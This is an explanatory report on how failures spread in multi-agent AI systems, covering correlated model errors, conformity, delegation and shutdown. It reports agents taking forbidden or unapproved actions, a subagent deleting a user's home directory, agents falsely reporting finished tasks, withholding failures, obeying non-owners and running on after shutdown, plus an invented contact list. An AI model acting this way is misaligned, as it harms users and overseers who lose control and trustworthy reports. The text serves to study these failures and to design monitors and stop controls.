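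The second route carried a copy made before the fault, so the design guaranteed that one intact version would arrive, but real faults may affect both copies. The low scores also include some runs with a correct answer, because Zhou and colleagues sometimes required the supporting evidence to arrive too. In one run, a message lost three required pieces of evidence, but the verifying agent approved it and the answer was still right. About 21% of the failures with complete records gave no immediate sign of trouble, and the share rose to 76% when only part of a message was missing.

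An agent that can look up lost information again may not need a second route for it. In website administration tasks, Zhou and colleagues deleted a table of results that an agent had just requested. In 82 of 110 runs with one of the models, the agent later received another table, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. When the same kind of fault occurred after the agent had finished browsing, none of the chain or hub runs succeeded, because no agent went back to the website.

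Better models helped much less than better links, because even a more capable model cannot recover evidence that never reaches it. For the same set of faults, switching to the system with the second route rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, while switching models rescued 0.2% to 4.5%.

The checking agent must also be free to reject what it receives. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduced 15 types of fault into three existing systems and measured the share of normally solved tasks that each system could still solve. MetaGPT, which writes software in a fixed sequence of roles, solved as few as 44% of those tasks when its plans were corrupted. Table-Critic, which answers questions about tables and has a judge that sends faulty work back for revision, still solved more than 89%.

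Jia and colleagues told agents to trust the others' output without checking it. MetaGPT then solved none of the tasks it had solved before. Table-Critic still solved 71% when it ran on DeepSeek-V3, but only 6% on GPT-5, although GPT-5 was the stronger model in normal conditions. They attribute the difference to GPT-5 following the harmful instruction more strictly.

The revision loop also gave little protection when the fault was in the user's request. With contradictory or vague requests, Table-Critic solved between 17% and 41% of its usual tasks. The judge had the same faulty request as the other agents, so it had no better standard to apply. By contrast, MetaGPT still solved more than 93% of its usual tasks when Jia and colleagues duplicated messages or sent them in circles. Ordinary software in MetaGPT removes duplicates and detects loops without relying on a model.

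The three systems did different kinds of work, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of their links from the effect of their tasks. It still supports the same conclusion as the other experiments, that a useful checker needs independent evidence and the power to send work back.

In the laboratory purchase, the error came from the orchestrator. The payment agent was well placed to catch it because all three orders passed through that agent. Ordinary software that kept a running total would have stopped the second payment.

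### Failures that cross organisations

Once the laboratory pays, its error can affect other companies. A supplier's agent could interpret the unusually large orders as a rise in demand and buy more stock from a manufacturer. The orders would be genuine and the payments would clear, so neither company's records would look wrong. A filter like the one Xie and colleagues propose must sit between the agents, and the laboratory can install one only where it controls the messages.

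Economists have studied how losses spread between linked banks. In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015), Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi model banks that owe one another money, each with a limited cushion of spare funds. A bank whose loss exceeds its cushion passes the excess on to its creditors.

Suppose ten banks have a cushion of 5 million pounds each and one of them loses 28 million. It absorbs 5 million and passes on 23 million. If it owes the nine other banks equal amounts, they lose about 2.6 million each and all survive. If the banks instead form a ring, in which each owes money only to the next, the second bank loses the whole 23 million. It fails and passes on 18 million. Three more banks fail before the sixth absorbs the remaining 3 million.

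Suppose the first bank loses 60 million, which is more than all ten cushions combined. If its debts are spread equally, each of the other nine banks loses about 6.1 million and all ten fail, as they would in the ring. Two separate groups of five would do better, because only the first bank's group would fail and the other would lose nothing.

The paper's main result is that dense links are the safest arrangement and the ring is the most fragile, as long as the loss is smaller than the banks' combined cushions and the banks owe one another enough. When the loss exceeds the combined cushions, dense links are as dangerous as the ring, and weakly connected groups are safer than either.

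The first half of the result does not apply to false information. A loss divided equally among nine creditors leaves each with a ninth of it, but a false message sent to nine agents reaches each of them in full. Extra links help only if they carry evidence that contradicts the message, as the second route did in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

The result applies more closely to things that agents can use up, such as money, stock or computing capacity. If one reagent supplier cannot deliver, purchasing agents can divide its orders among the others, and nobody runs short as long as those suppliers have enough spare stock. If the orders exceed that stock, the same links spread the shortage to customers who never dealt with the first supplier. Keeping some groups of organisations only loosely connected limits both this damage and the reach of a false message.

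Organisations that never deal with one another can still depend on the same vendor. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day. That failure did not involve AI agents, but a faulty update to a model or agent that many firms rent from one vendor could spread in the same way, whether or not the firms had links to one another.

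### What financial authorities have observed

The plunge in US share prices on 6 May 2010 is a well-documented case of automated systems from different firms reacting to one another. Prices fell and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. According to a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, one investor's program had begun to sell futures contracts worth 4.1 billion dollars. High-frequency trading programs bought some of them and rapidly resold them to one another. In 14 seconds, these programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The exchange's software then halted trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and soon began to rise.

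These were conventional trading algorithms. For newer AI, the authorities' warnings in 2025 and 2026 mostly describe scenarios. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) that firms with similar models could take similar positions and then all sell at once in a crisis. It also considered a trading model that learns that market stress is profitable and acts to make stress more likely. The Committee had not seen either happen. In a 2024 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, only 2% of UK financial firms' uses of AI involved fully autonomous decisions.

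The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from major economies, reported in October 2025 that efforts to monitor such risks were still at an early stage. It paid particular attention to firms' existing dependence on a few AI providers. A market failure starting with one of those providers remains hypothetical.

In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury for waiting to see how AI in finance would develop. It asked the Bank and the Authority to run stress tests for a market shock driven by AI. These tests would need to let the firms' systems respond to one another, because the trading programs of 2010 did their damage by trading with each other.

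## Why agents that check one another can share the same mistake

A checking agent is useful only if it is often right when the others are wrong. Models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes even when they work separately. Agents that read one another's answers may also drop a correct answer because the majority gave a different one. Using models from several companies might reduce the mistakes that come from training, but would not by itself stop agents from giving in to a majority.

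### What a vote of three is worth

Suppose the laboratory adds three agents that vote on whether an order is sound, and the majority decides. Each agent is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, exactly two agents are wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7% of cases and all three in 0.1³ = 0.1%, so the majority is wrong in 2.8%. If the agents always give the same answer, the majority is wrong in 10% of cases, the same as a single agent.

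Now suppose the agents all give the same answer in 60% of cases and answer independently in the rest. The majority is then wrong in 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2.8% = 7.1% of cases.

| How the agents answer | Majority of three is wrong | Majority of nine is wrong | Share of unanimous votes of three that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2.8% | 0.09% | 0.14% |
| As one in 60% of cases | 7.1% | 6.0% | 6.8% |
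| Always as one | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Extra agents help only in the cases where they answer independently, so in the middle row a panel of any size still has an error rate of at least 6%. Unanimity also becomes much weaker evidence. A unanimous vote is wrong about once in 15 times when errors are partly shared, compared with about once in 730 when agents are independent.

### How often models make the same mistakes

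Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of over 350 models. On HELM, a set of tests run by Stanford University, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so choosing among them at random would have produced 33%. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

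This 60% and the 60% in the worked example measure different things. Kim, Garg and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, so their figure does not show how often two models fail together. In the example, 60% is the share of all cases, right or wrong, in which the agents answer as if they were a single agent. The example also has only two possible answers, so two wrong agents always agree, even if their errors are independent.

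The correlation between models' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models are always wrong together. In the worked example it is 0.6. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average of 0.39 among nine models from seven companies. At that correlation, the majority of three in the example would be wrong in 5.6% of cases.

Kohli's models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. In general, k judges with average correlation φ are worth k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ) independent votes, which gives 2.2 for the nine models. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this number above 1/φ, or 2.6.

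The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, barely better than its best member alone (71.8%). Nine judges with independent errors would have scored about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous votes were wrong 9% of the time. Other ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's score and the independent judges' score, even when the weights were chosen using the correct answers. Some shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences that most people did not choose, but differences in how much people disagreed explained only 7% to 14% of the gap on these items.

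Models also fail together on problems with definite answers. Chen (*When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. Every model failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A vote can only pick an answer that some model gave, so no voting rule could have scored above 94.8%. From the correlations between pairs of models, Chen estimated that every model would fail on only about 2% of the problems, which suggests that pairwise correlations understate how often a large group fails together.

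Whether models all fail together also depends on the form of the question. At least one model answered each multiple-choice science question correctly, but when Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions, every model failed on 10 of them. A list of options lets some model in a large group guess correctly, and most of the work that companies give to agents has no such list.

Shared training is a likely cause of these correlations, though some questions may be hard for any model. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models agreed more on errors when they came from the same company, and also when they were more accurate. On HELM, a shared company was associated with about 2 percentage points more agreement, and one standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model with more than 5. On the second set of questions, a shared company was associated with nearly 7 points more agreement,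 and the same increase in accuracy with just over 1. More accurate models may share more of their errors partly because the questions they still miss have a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key.

Using models from different companies also does not guarantee independence. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

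### When agents make identical choices

Agents running on similar models can cause trouble even when no single choice is a mistake. In August 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which 30 agents running on the same model all started building a game at once. Eighteen of them gave their branch, a separate working copy of the code, the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When another group was told to create something impressive, more than half of its agents built one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though the agents could message each other.

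The harm was greater when the agents competed for something scarce. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Frequent requests can work for one agent, but they block the queue when every agent makes them. If a second copy of the same model had checked this tactic, it might well have approved it.

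Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different information and run on different models. It suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules for using the queue, but whether this works would depend on their instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

### Yielding to a majority

The psychologist Solomon Asch showed in 1951 that people will go along with a group that is plainly wrong. His participants did so in about 32% of the trials in which the actors around them all gave the same wrong answer, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). Researchers have since run similar tests on language models, using scripted answers instead of actors.

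Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, gave 11 models 3,299 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after six other agents had answered. They counted the questions that each model got right alone but wrong after the other agents had answered. The averages below cover the largest model in each of five families.

| What the six other agents did | Correct answers lost |
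|---|---|
| Gave the same wrong answer | 23.5% |
| Were right in earlier rounds, then gave the same wrong answer | 31.3% |
| Were wrong in earlier rounds, then gave the correct answer | 47.2% |

Weng and colleagues call all three figures conformity rates, but in the last setting the models rejected the correct majority answer, so 47.2% measures distrust of agents that had been wrong before. Model size made a large difference in the plain test, where Qwen2 lost 95% of its correct answers with 7 billion parameters and 29% with 72 billion.

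Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, ran similar tests on four small models with up to nine other participants. The models conformed more often as the number of participants grew, and when they had been less confident in their own answer. They also conformed more on hard subjects, where a second opinion would have been most valuable. Across 57 subjects, the correlation between Llama 3's accuracy and its rate of conformity was −0.78. Llama 3's accuracy hardly fell when the participants gave different wrong answers, so the harm came from participants agreeing on the same wrong answer.

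All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and larger models in the same families usually resisted better. Newer models still show the problem when they make decisions as a group, particularly when each agent has information the others lack.

### Facts that only one agent has

Psychologists use "hidden profile" tasks to test whether a group can combine what its members know. In these tasks, the facts everyone has favour the wrong choice, and the facts that favour the right one are spread among individual members. *Consilience* (2026) cites a review of studies with people that found groups spent much more of their discussion on facts they all had than on facts only one member had.

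Anthropic gave tasks of this kind to groups of four agents, which discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. Each model was tested in 400 runs. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the right option in about 85% of runs, while groups running on the other models did so in 17% to 36%. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time.

The decision was therefore easy, and the groups failed because they did not combine their facts. Most groups chose correctly less than half the time, worse than tossing a coin between the two options, because the facts all members had favored the wrong one. More capable models did better, but even the Mythos 5 groups fell well short of one agent with all the facts.

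Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, developed a model of when a correct minority can win over such a group. They asked each agent for its public answer and, separately, for an answer that no other agent would see. The model uses three rates:

- c is how often an agent that privately disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway;
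- a is how often an agent that does this also changes its private answer to match;
- γ is how much more often visible disagreement moves an agent from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

When almost every agent is wrong, each round multiplies the number of agents with the right answer by 1 − c × a + (1 − c) × γ, where c is how often agents hide their disagreement. This minority grows only if c is below γ / (γ + a). If a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, for example, it grows only if agents hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time.

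Mansuri and colleagues tested nine models in August and September 2026. As the theoretical model predicts, discussion helped less the further c rose above the threshold, although the pattern was unclear on one of the four sets of tasks. Telling agents to answer honestly lowered c, and telling them to value cohesion raised it. But making agents always state their private answer improved only GPT-4o-mini, one of four models. The other three already gave the same answer in public and in private.

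Models that reason at length before answering stated their disagreement more often, but they privately adopted the majority's answer more readily and tended to share only the facts that supported their own answer. Turning off their reasoning made discussion more useful. Each agent in these tests could share at most one fact per round and could not argue its case in ordinary sentences, so the result may not hold for freer discussion.

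### The contact list that never existed

AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* describes agents from different companies accepting the same falsehood. In the AI Village project, agents each have their own computer, work towards long-term goals and talk in a group chat that the public can join. In 2025, four of the agents were organising a gathering in a San Francisco park. They ran on OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.

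The o3 agent invented a mailing list of 93 people and told the Sonnet agent to look it up. The Sonnet agent took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one with "Mailing-List-Export-93" in its name. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, even though several people repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. The Opus agent eventually tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the project's help desk.

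The case shows that using different models does not always prevent shared mistakes. Only one agent made the original mistake, so the four models did not need to share a flaw from training for it to spread. The others accepted the claim without questioning it, and AI Village reports that its agents tended to record things o3 had made up as facts in their own memories. This is a single case involving models from 2025, and nobody ran the same project with four copies of one model for comparison.

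### Does mixing models help?

Experiments confirm that mixing models has a small effect. If two models each have an error rate of p and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong in a fraction p² + ρ × p × (1 − p) of cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use a general form of this formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* to separate the effects of accuracy and correlation. They tested pairs drawn from 15 open models on true and false claims, and used simple classifiers to read a verdict from each model's internal activity.

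With one type of classifier, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If each model is wrong 10% of the time, both would be wrong together 4.2% of the time at the higher correlation and 3.3% at the lower one. Cutting both error rates to 7% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce shared errors more, to 2.8%.

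In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different families reduced shared mistakes only slightly. With one type of classifier, both models accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With a second type, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%, but this difference disappeared when the researchers left out some less accurate models that appeared only in mixed pairs.

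A majority vote among different models can be less accurate than the best model alone if some of the models are much weaker than others. Chen formed every possible group of three from 15 models and found that on hard questions the majority scored on average 10 percentage points below the group's best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best model on 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4%.

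Chen found that when models were about equally good, using three different ones beat taking three answers from the single best one by 2.7 points on average. A company could reasonably mix models of similar quality for that gain, but replacing a strong checker with a weaker one from another supplier would probably make the system worse.

### Blind votes and assigned dissent

Blind voting, in which agents answer before they see what the others wrote, prevents conformity. In *POIROT* (2026), agents voted on which agent in a group had caused a failure, either blind or after reading one another's reports. Reading the reports made unanimous votes more common in all nine combinations of model and test, with the range rising from 0–39% of cases to 30–79%. In the clearest case, the group's accuracy fell by 49 percentage points.

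Blind voting cannot remove mistakes that come from training. Kohli's nine models never saw one another's answers, yet their votes were equivalent to only about two independent ones. Blind voting also prevents agents from combining facts, which the hidden-profile tasks require. A group could record blind answers first and then exchange evidence, so that any later changes are visible. None of these experiments compared that combination with the alternatives.

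Another remedy is to assign one agent to disagree. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, an extra participant with a different wrong answer made models less likely to follow the majority, especially the two models that had conformed most. A similar change reduced agreement with users who suggested a wrong answer. When the user's message also named a second wrong answer, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 agreed with the user 12% of the time instead of 25%, and the version without instruction tuning 41% instead of 63%. But the message in their example added the second answer with "or", which also makes the user sound less certain.

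Weng and colleagues got mixed results from adding a single dissenter and from asking the models to check their answers again. In the setting where the other agents had been right in earlier rounds, a dissenter raised Qwen2's rate of lost answers from about 30% to 40%. The dissenter gave the correct answer but had been wrong in every earlier round, which may have counted against it. In the same setting, rechecking cut Llama 3's rate from 44% to 23% but raised Qwen2's from 31% to 45%.

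Most remedies that helped models resist wrong answers also made them less likely to accept right ones, according to a study of 23 models by Hussain and Nielbo, summarised in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026). Extra reasoning improved both resistance to wrong answers and acceptance of right ones on questions that a model could work out for itself, but the trade-off remained on tests of specialist science and factual recall.

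A simple test can expose some shared mistakes without anyone knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the test caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted in their written answers, depending on the type of question. It misses any case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Detecting those cases requires evidence from outside the models, such as the supplier's own record of what the laboratory ordered.

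## How instructions and permissions change when work is delegated

A subagent often doesn't see the principal's request. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes software for building personal agents, explains that the orchestrator usually describes a task in ordinary sentences, the subagent interprets the description, and only the result comes back. This keeps the orchestrator's context short, but the subagent has no way to know what the description left out. A handoff can also give a subagent permissions that the principal never meant to grant.

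### One instruction, followed down the chain

Suppose the laboratory had given its orchestrator a slightly fuller instruction. The table follows four details of it to one of the buying agents.

| What the laboratory wrote | What the buying agent received | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Spend at most 20,000 pounds in total | Spend at most 20,000 pounds | Three agents can each spend the whole sum |
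| The experiments start on 1 March | Nothing about dates | The agent picks a cheap supplier that delivers in April |
| Use approved suppliers, except for enzymes, which they don't stock | Use approved suppliers | The agent reports that it can't find the enzymes |
| We will probably need about 40 litres of solvent | Buy 40 litres of solvent | The agent orders a guess as if someone had measured it |

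Of these losses, the change to the spending limit is the hardest to notice because the wording hardly changes. The laboratory limited the total cost of all orders, but each buying agent received a limit on its own order. The possible overspend therefore grows with the number of agents, and ten of them could together spend 200,000 pounds without breaking their limits.

The orchestrator could instead give each project a fixed share of the money, but this could block an order even when the total is within the limit. If the projects need 10,000, 5,000 and 4,000 pounds, for example, an equal split of about 6,667 pounds each would block the first order. A shared balance avoids this, but every payment must go through the software that manages it. The software sets aside the money for each order before processing the next, so the same money can't be committed to two orders.

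Handoffs can also add information to a request. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) studied orchestrators that send research questions to a second model, and found that the orchestrators sometimes added unsupported information to the questions. Single agents did this as well, but a subagent has no easy way to tell such an addition from the user's own words. Subagents also left out information when they reported back. In one case, a subagent couldn't open a World Bank page because the site bars automated visitors. It didn't report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed the same way.

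### What newer models still leave out

Older models garbled messages that passed through many agents. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) cites a study in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages. But in the paper's own tests, a strong model preserved at least 97.3% of the facts after six handoffs. With most message formats, the few missing facts were mainly lost when the first agent wrote the first message.

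Those agents only had to pass a message on. An orchestrator must also decide what a subagent needs to know, and newer models still get this wrong. In an example from *AppSci-Bench* (2026), an orchestrator running on Claude Opus 4.8 was building a program to review contracts. The orchestrator's instructions gave the exact name of the field that would contain each contract, but it told a coding subagent to expect files without giving the field's name. The subagent's code looked under three other names, so the finished program never read the contract it was supposed to review.

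The best-known count of such failures comes from Mert Cemri and colleagues (2025). They collected more than 1,600 traces, or records of runs, from seven frameworks for building multi-agent systems. Their taxonomy, MAST, sorts the failures into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and faulty checking of the result. Misalignment between agents accounted for 32.3% of the failures.

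That share includes failures that can happen without a second agent. The largest type in the group, at about 13% of all failures, is one of these: an agent's actions don't match its stated reasoning. Drifting off the task accounts for 7.4%, failing to ask for clarification for 6.8%, and withholding information for less than 1%. These percentages are shares of all failures, so they don't show how often a system fails.

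Cemri and colleagues used models from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families, which newer models have overtaken. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to agents that diagnose technical faults. Of the three models it compared, Gemini 3 Flash consistently had the fewest failures and diagnosed the most faults correctly. The 2025 percentages are therefore useful for knowing which failures to look for, but they are a poor estimate of current rates.

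### Limits that stop working

A lost limit does the most harm when the subagent has the tools to break it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 600 office tasks around this situation in *MasDrift*, without any attempt to trick the agents. In each task, the agents must do preparatory work but get the user's approval before taking certain actions, and they have tools for both. In one task, for example, they must check and prepare payments to suppliers but not issue them.

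Agents took a reserved action in 2.7% of tasks with one level of supervisors and in 19.8% with three levels, although the three-level system completed only 4.6 percentage points more tasks. A single agent with the same tools took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks. Groups of peers without a supervisor did so in 0.7%, but they completed only 86.1% of tasks, compared with 97.1% for the supervised systems. The deeper systems also had more agents and handoffs, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of depth.

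Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to coordination rather than model strength, but the model that receives the handoff evidently matters too. In their results, a strong lead agent directing weaker ones overstepped in 12.5% of tasks, compared with 0.6% for a team made up entirely of the strong model.

A subagent can also receive a limit and treat it as advice. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied chains of agents in which a reviewer had correctly found that a required approval was missing. In their example, a company must approve a document before anyone sends it outside. The handoff mentions the missing approval but describes it as a formality to complete later. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and sends the document anyway.

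Agents took the forbidden action in 60.8% of runs when the handoff left the problem for someone else to settle. After several rounds of summarising, 97.2% of handoffs no longer presented the missing approval as a reason to stop, yet only 31.9% of runs ended in a forbidden action. Many faulty handoffs therefore cause no visible harm, so a company that checks only outcomes will miss them.

Sun and colleagues designed these conditions to weaken the limit. They also told the acting agent to rely on the handoff and not to let mere caveats stop it. The results show how a limit can stop constraining an agent, but the rates are probably higher than they would be in practice.

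### Acting on another agent's permission

A confused deputy is a program that has a permission and uses it for someone who lacks it. In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a protected folder containing the company's billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the output file, and the compiler overwrote it.

In the laboratory, the buying agents can't pay but the payment agent can. If a buying agent requests a payment that the laboratory never approved, the request will still pass a check on whether the payment agent is allowed to pay. The check should instead establish whether the laboratory approved that payment.

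Language models tend to treat a message from another agent as an instruction from a user. Both arrive as text, and, as Reid and colleagues explain, developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind a prompt. An agent that lacks a permission may also be able to start a new agent that has it.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, applies the management concept of a "zone of indifference" to AI agents. The zone is the range of orders a subordinate carries out without thinking about them, and for current models it includes almost anything that doesn't break a safety rule. In a long chain, every agent may pass on a slightly wrong request because nothing in it is forbidden. The paper proposes that agents stop and question the sender, or ask a person, when a permitted request is ambiguous in its context.

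Default settings can make permissions too broad from the start. In *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents that run on small models, subagents inherit the parent agent's tools unless the developer changes the setting. Xu and colleagues describe an accident in July 2026 in which a user asked OpenAI's Codex to clean up one project folder and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the accident to an agent with full access to the file system, which the user's request had not authorised.

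### Two weeks with live agents

In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks using a group of live agents and trying to make them fail. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes eleven cases from this work. The agents ran on OpenClaw with the models Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and had email accounts, a chat service, persistent memory and the ability to run programs.

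Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and damaged their own systems. In several cases, they reported finishing a task when they had not. One agent disabled its own email program to protect a secret a stranger had told it, without making sure the secret was gone. Unsafe practices also passed from one agent to another.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures happen and did not estimate how often. Their set-up was also riskier than OpenClaw's security advice allows, because several people could instruct the same agent and the agents had unrestricted access to their machines. Companies that follow the advice should see fewer of these failures, but an agent that serves many customers or colleagues will still receive messages from people who aren't its principal.

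### Handoffs with fixed fields

One remedy for lost instructions is to replace free text with a form. The developer decides which details a handoff must contain, the sending agent fills them in, and ordinary software rejects the handoff if a field is empty. For the laboratory, the form could have separate fields for the project's budget, the shared total, the delivery date and any exceptions, with a box beside each quantity to mark it as confirmed or estimated.

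Sun and colleagues tested a form with four fields: whether the action is blocked, what condition is unmet, who can resolve it, and what the agent may do meanwhile. They gave each of 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, to two acting agents. Without the fields, 85.2% of runs ended in a forbidden action, and with all four, none did. Removing only the first field led to failures in 7.0% of runs, while removing any other single field led to none.

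The researchers filled in the fields from the correct record, but an orchestrator that has already misunderstood a limit can fill them in wrongly, for instance by entering 20,000 as each project's budget. The format may also matter less than whether the limit is stated at all. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) reviews a study in which making limits explicit reduced leaks of private information, but a form with typed fields did not reliably do better than plain text. In another study it reviews, shortening an agent's context dropped secondary limits, and a separate channel for limits restored them.

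A form costs flexibility because someone must know in advance which details will matter, which is hard for a general-purpose agent.

### Permissions that narrow at each step

A second remedy limits what a subagent can do, regardless of its instructions. The delegating agent may pass on only part of its own authority, and software outside the model enforces this limit. Tomašev and colleagues recommend giving each subagent access only to what its subtask needs, down to single operations such as reading certain rows of a database.

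The permission can carry other conditions. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes permissions that apply only in one region, allow a fixed number of further handoffs, or need approval from several principals. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of an owner who lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The permission expires at the end of that period, but the owner can revoke it sooner.

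Requiring each delegated permission to be no wider than the delegator's own would not have been enough to protect the laboratory, because every buying agent's permission already met that requirement. For anything that agents use up, such as money, the combined permissions that an agent delegates must not exceed its own.

Narrowing permissions can also block legitimate work. Xu and colleagues tested a version in which permissions could be removed but not added as they were passed down the chain. It blocked up to 54.5% of the actions the tasks required and reduced task completion by up to 36.3 percentage points, probably because agents near the top can't foresee every tool a later agent will need.

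Developers face the same trade-off in their products. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM and found that the developers often controlled risk by restricting the qualities that make agents useful, such as autonomy and the ability to pursue complex goals. The developers also lacked reliable ways to check whether their controls worked.

### Checking authority again before each act

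A third remedy leaves the permissions broad and checks each important action just before it happens. Xu and colleagues built a monitor that compares every pending action with the user's original request, then allows it, refuses it or asks for confirmation. It reduced unauthorised actions with all six combinations of models they tested, and lowered the task completion rate by only 1.6 percentage points overall. This remedy has had the best results of those tested on whole tasks.

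Sun and colleagues found a similar effect when they told the acting agent to check for authorisation. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% of runs to 1.6%, and stricter versions of the instruction stopped them entirely. But the handoffs remained as damaged as before, so an agent that received the same text without that instruction could still act on it.

The monitor would need the running total of the laboratory's orders as well as the original request, because each order looks acceptable when compared with the request alone. When the acting agent belongs to another company, the monitor may not even have the original request, because the laboratory may not want its suppliers to know its budget.

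Tomašev and colleagues propose stricter checks for higher-stakes work. Agents would have standing permission for routine work that is easy to undo. For high-stakes work, they would receive permission only when they need it and only for the length of the task, sometimes with a person's approval. In a long delegation chain, some agents would have to stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority, unless they accepted full liability for everything further down the chain. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that small tasks may not justify the overhead, and that people who receive too many requests start to approve them by habit. They report no test of the design.

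### Stopping work that has already been handed on

Even a principal who notices a mistake in time may be unable to stop it. Reid and colleagues warn that subagents can keep running, unsupervised, after their orchestrator has been shut down. Some systems are designed to work this way. In *Prime Agent* (2026), a background program keeps agents and subagents running when the user disconnects, which suits long jobs but means that closing the window does not stop them.

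The stop controls that developers can buy or download are often weak. *Airlock* (2026) compares several. A2A, a protocol through which agents exchange tasks, lets an operator ask to cancel one task at a time but does not guarantee that the cancellation will succeed. CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, has time limits but no command to stop or cancel a run.

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six frameworks using small programs without a language model. Five of the frameworks can pause for a person's approval before an action. In all five, an action in one branch of the work went ahead while a parallel branch waited for approval, so a person could reject a plan after part of it had happened. Some actions also took effect after a run had been cancelled or timed out. With live models, actions went ahead when they should have been stopped in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more ordinary customer-service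 tasks, the models made changes one at a time and the fault did not appear.

Khan's remedy is to route every action through a gate outside the framework. The gate holds actions during a pause and refuses them after a cancellation. In tests, it blocked every violation and added about a millisecond to each change, but it can't stop an action that bypasses it.

Other routes are common once several companies are involved. Suppose the laboratory cancels its purchase after a buying agent has placed an order in a supplier's queue. The orchestrator confirms the cancellation, its password stops working and its program ends. The supplier's system can still process the order. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, set out what a complete shutdown requires:

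1. The system stops issuing new permissions under the cancelled instruction.
2. Every service that could still act on the instruction starts refusing to do so.
3. Each service finds the tasks, reservations, timers and passwords that depend on the instruction, and closes or accounts for them.
4. The system matches messages sent with messages received, in case an order is still on its way.
5. It reports that the work has stopped, that it has not, or that the answer is unknown. Silence from a service counts as unknown.

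A subagent may also be working for someone else, so shutting down everything below the orchestrator could end work that another principal still wants. Zhu and Wang let such an agent continue if it has separate authority for that work. In a small test of their own software, actions already scheduled still took effect in the three runs that skipped the second step, but failed in the runs that included it. The method depends on every service taking part, and a laboratory can't demand that of every supplier.

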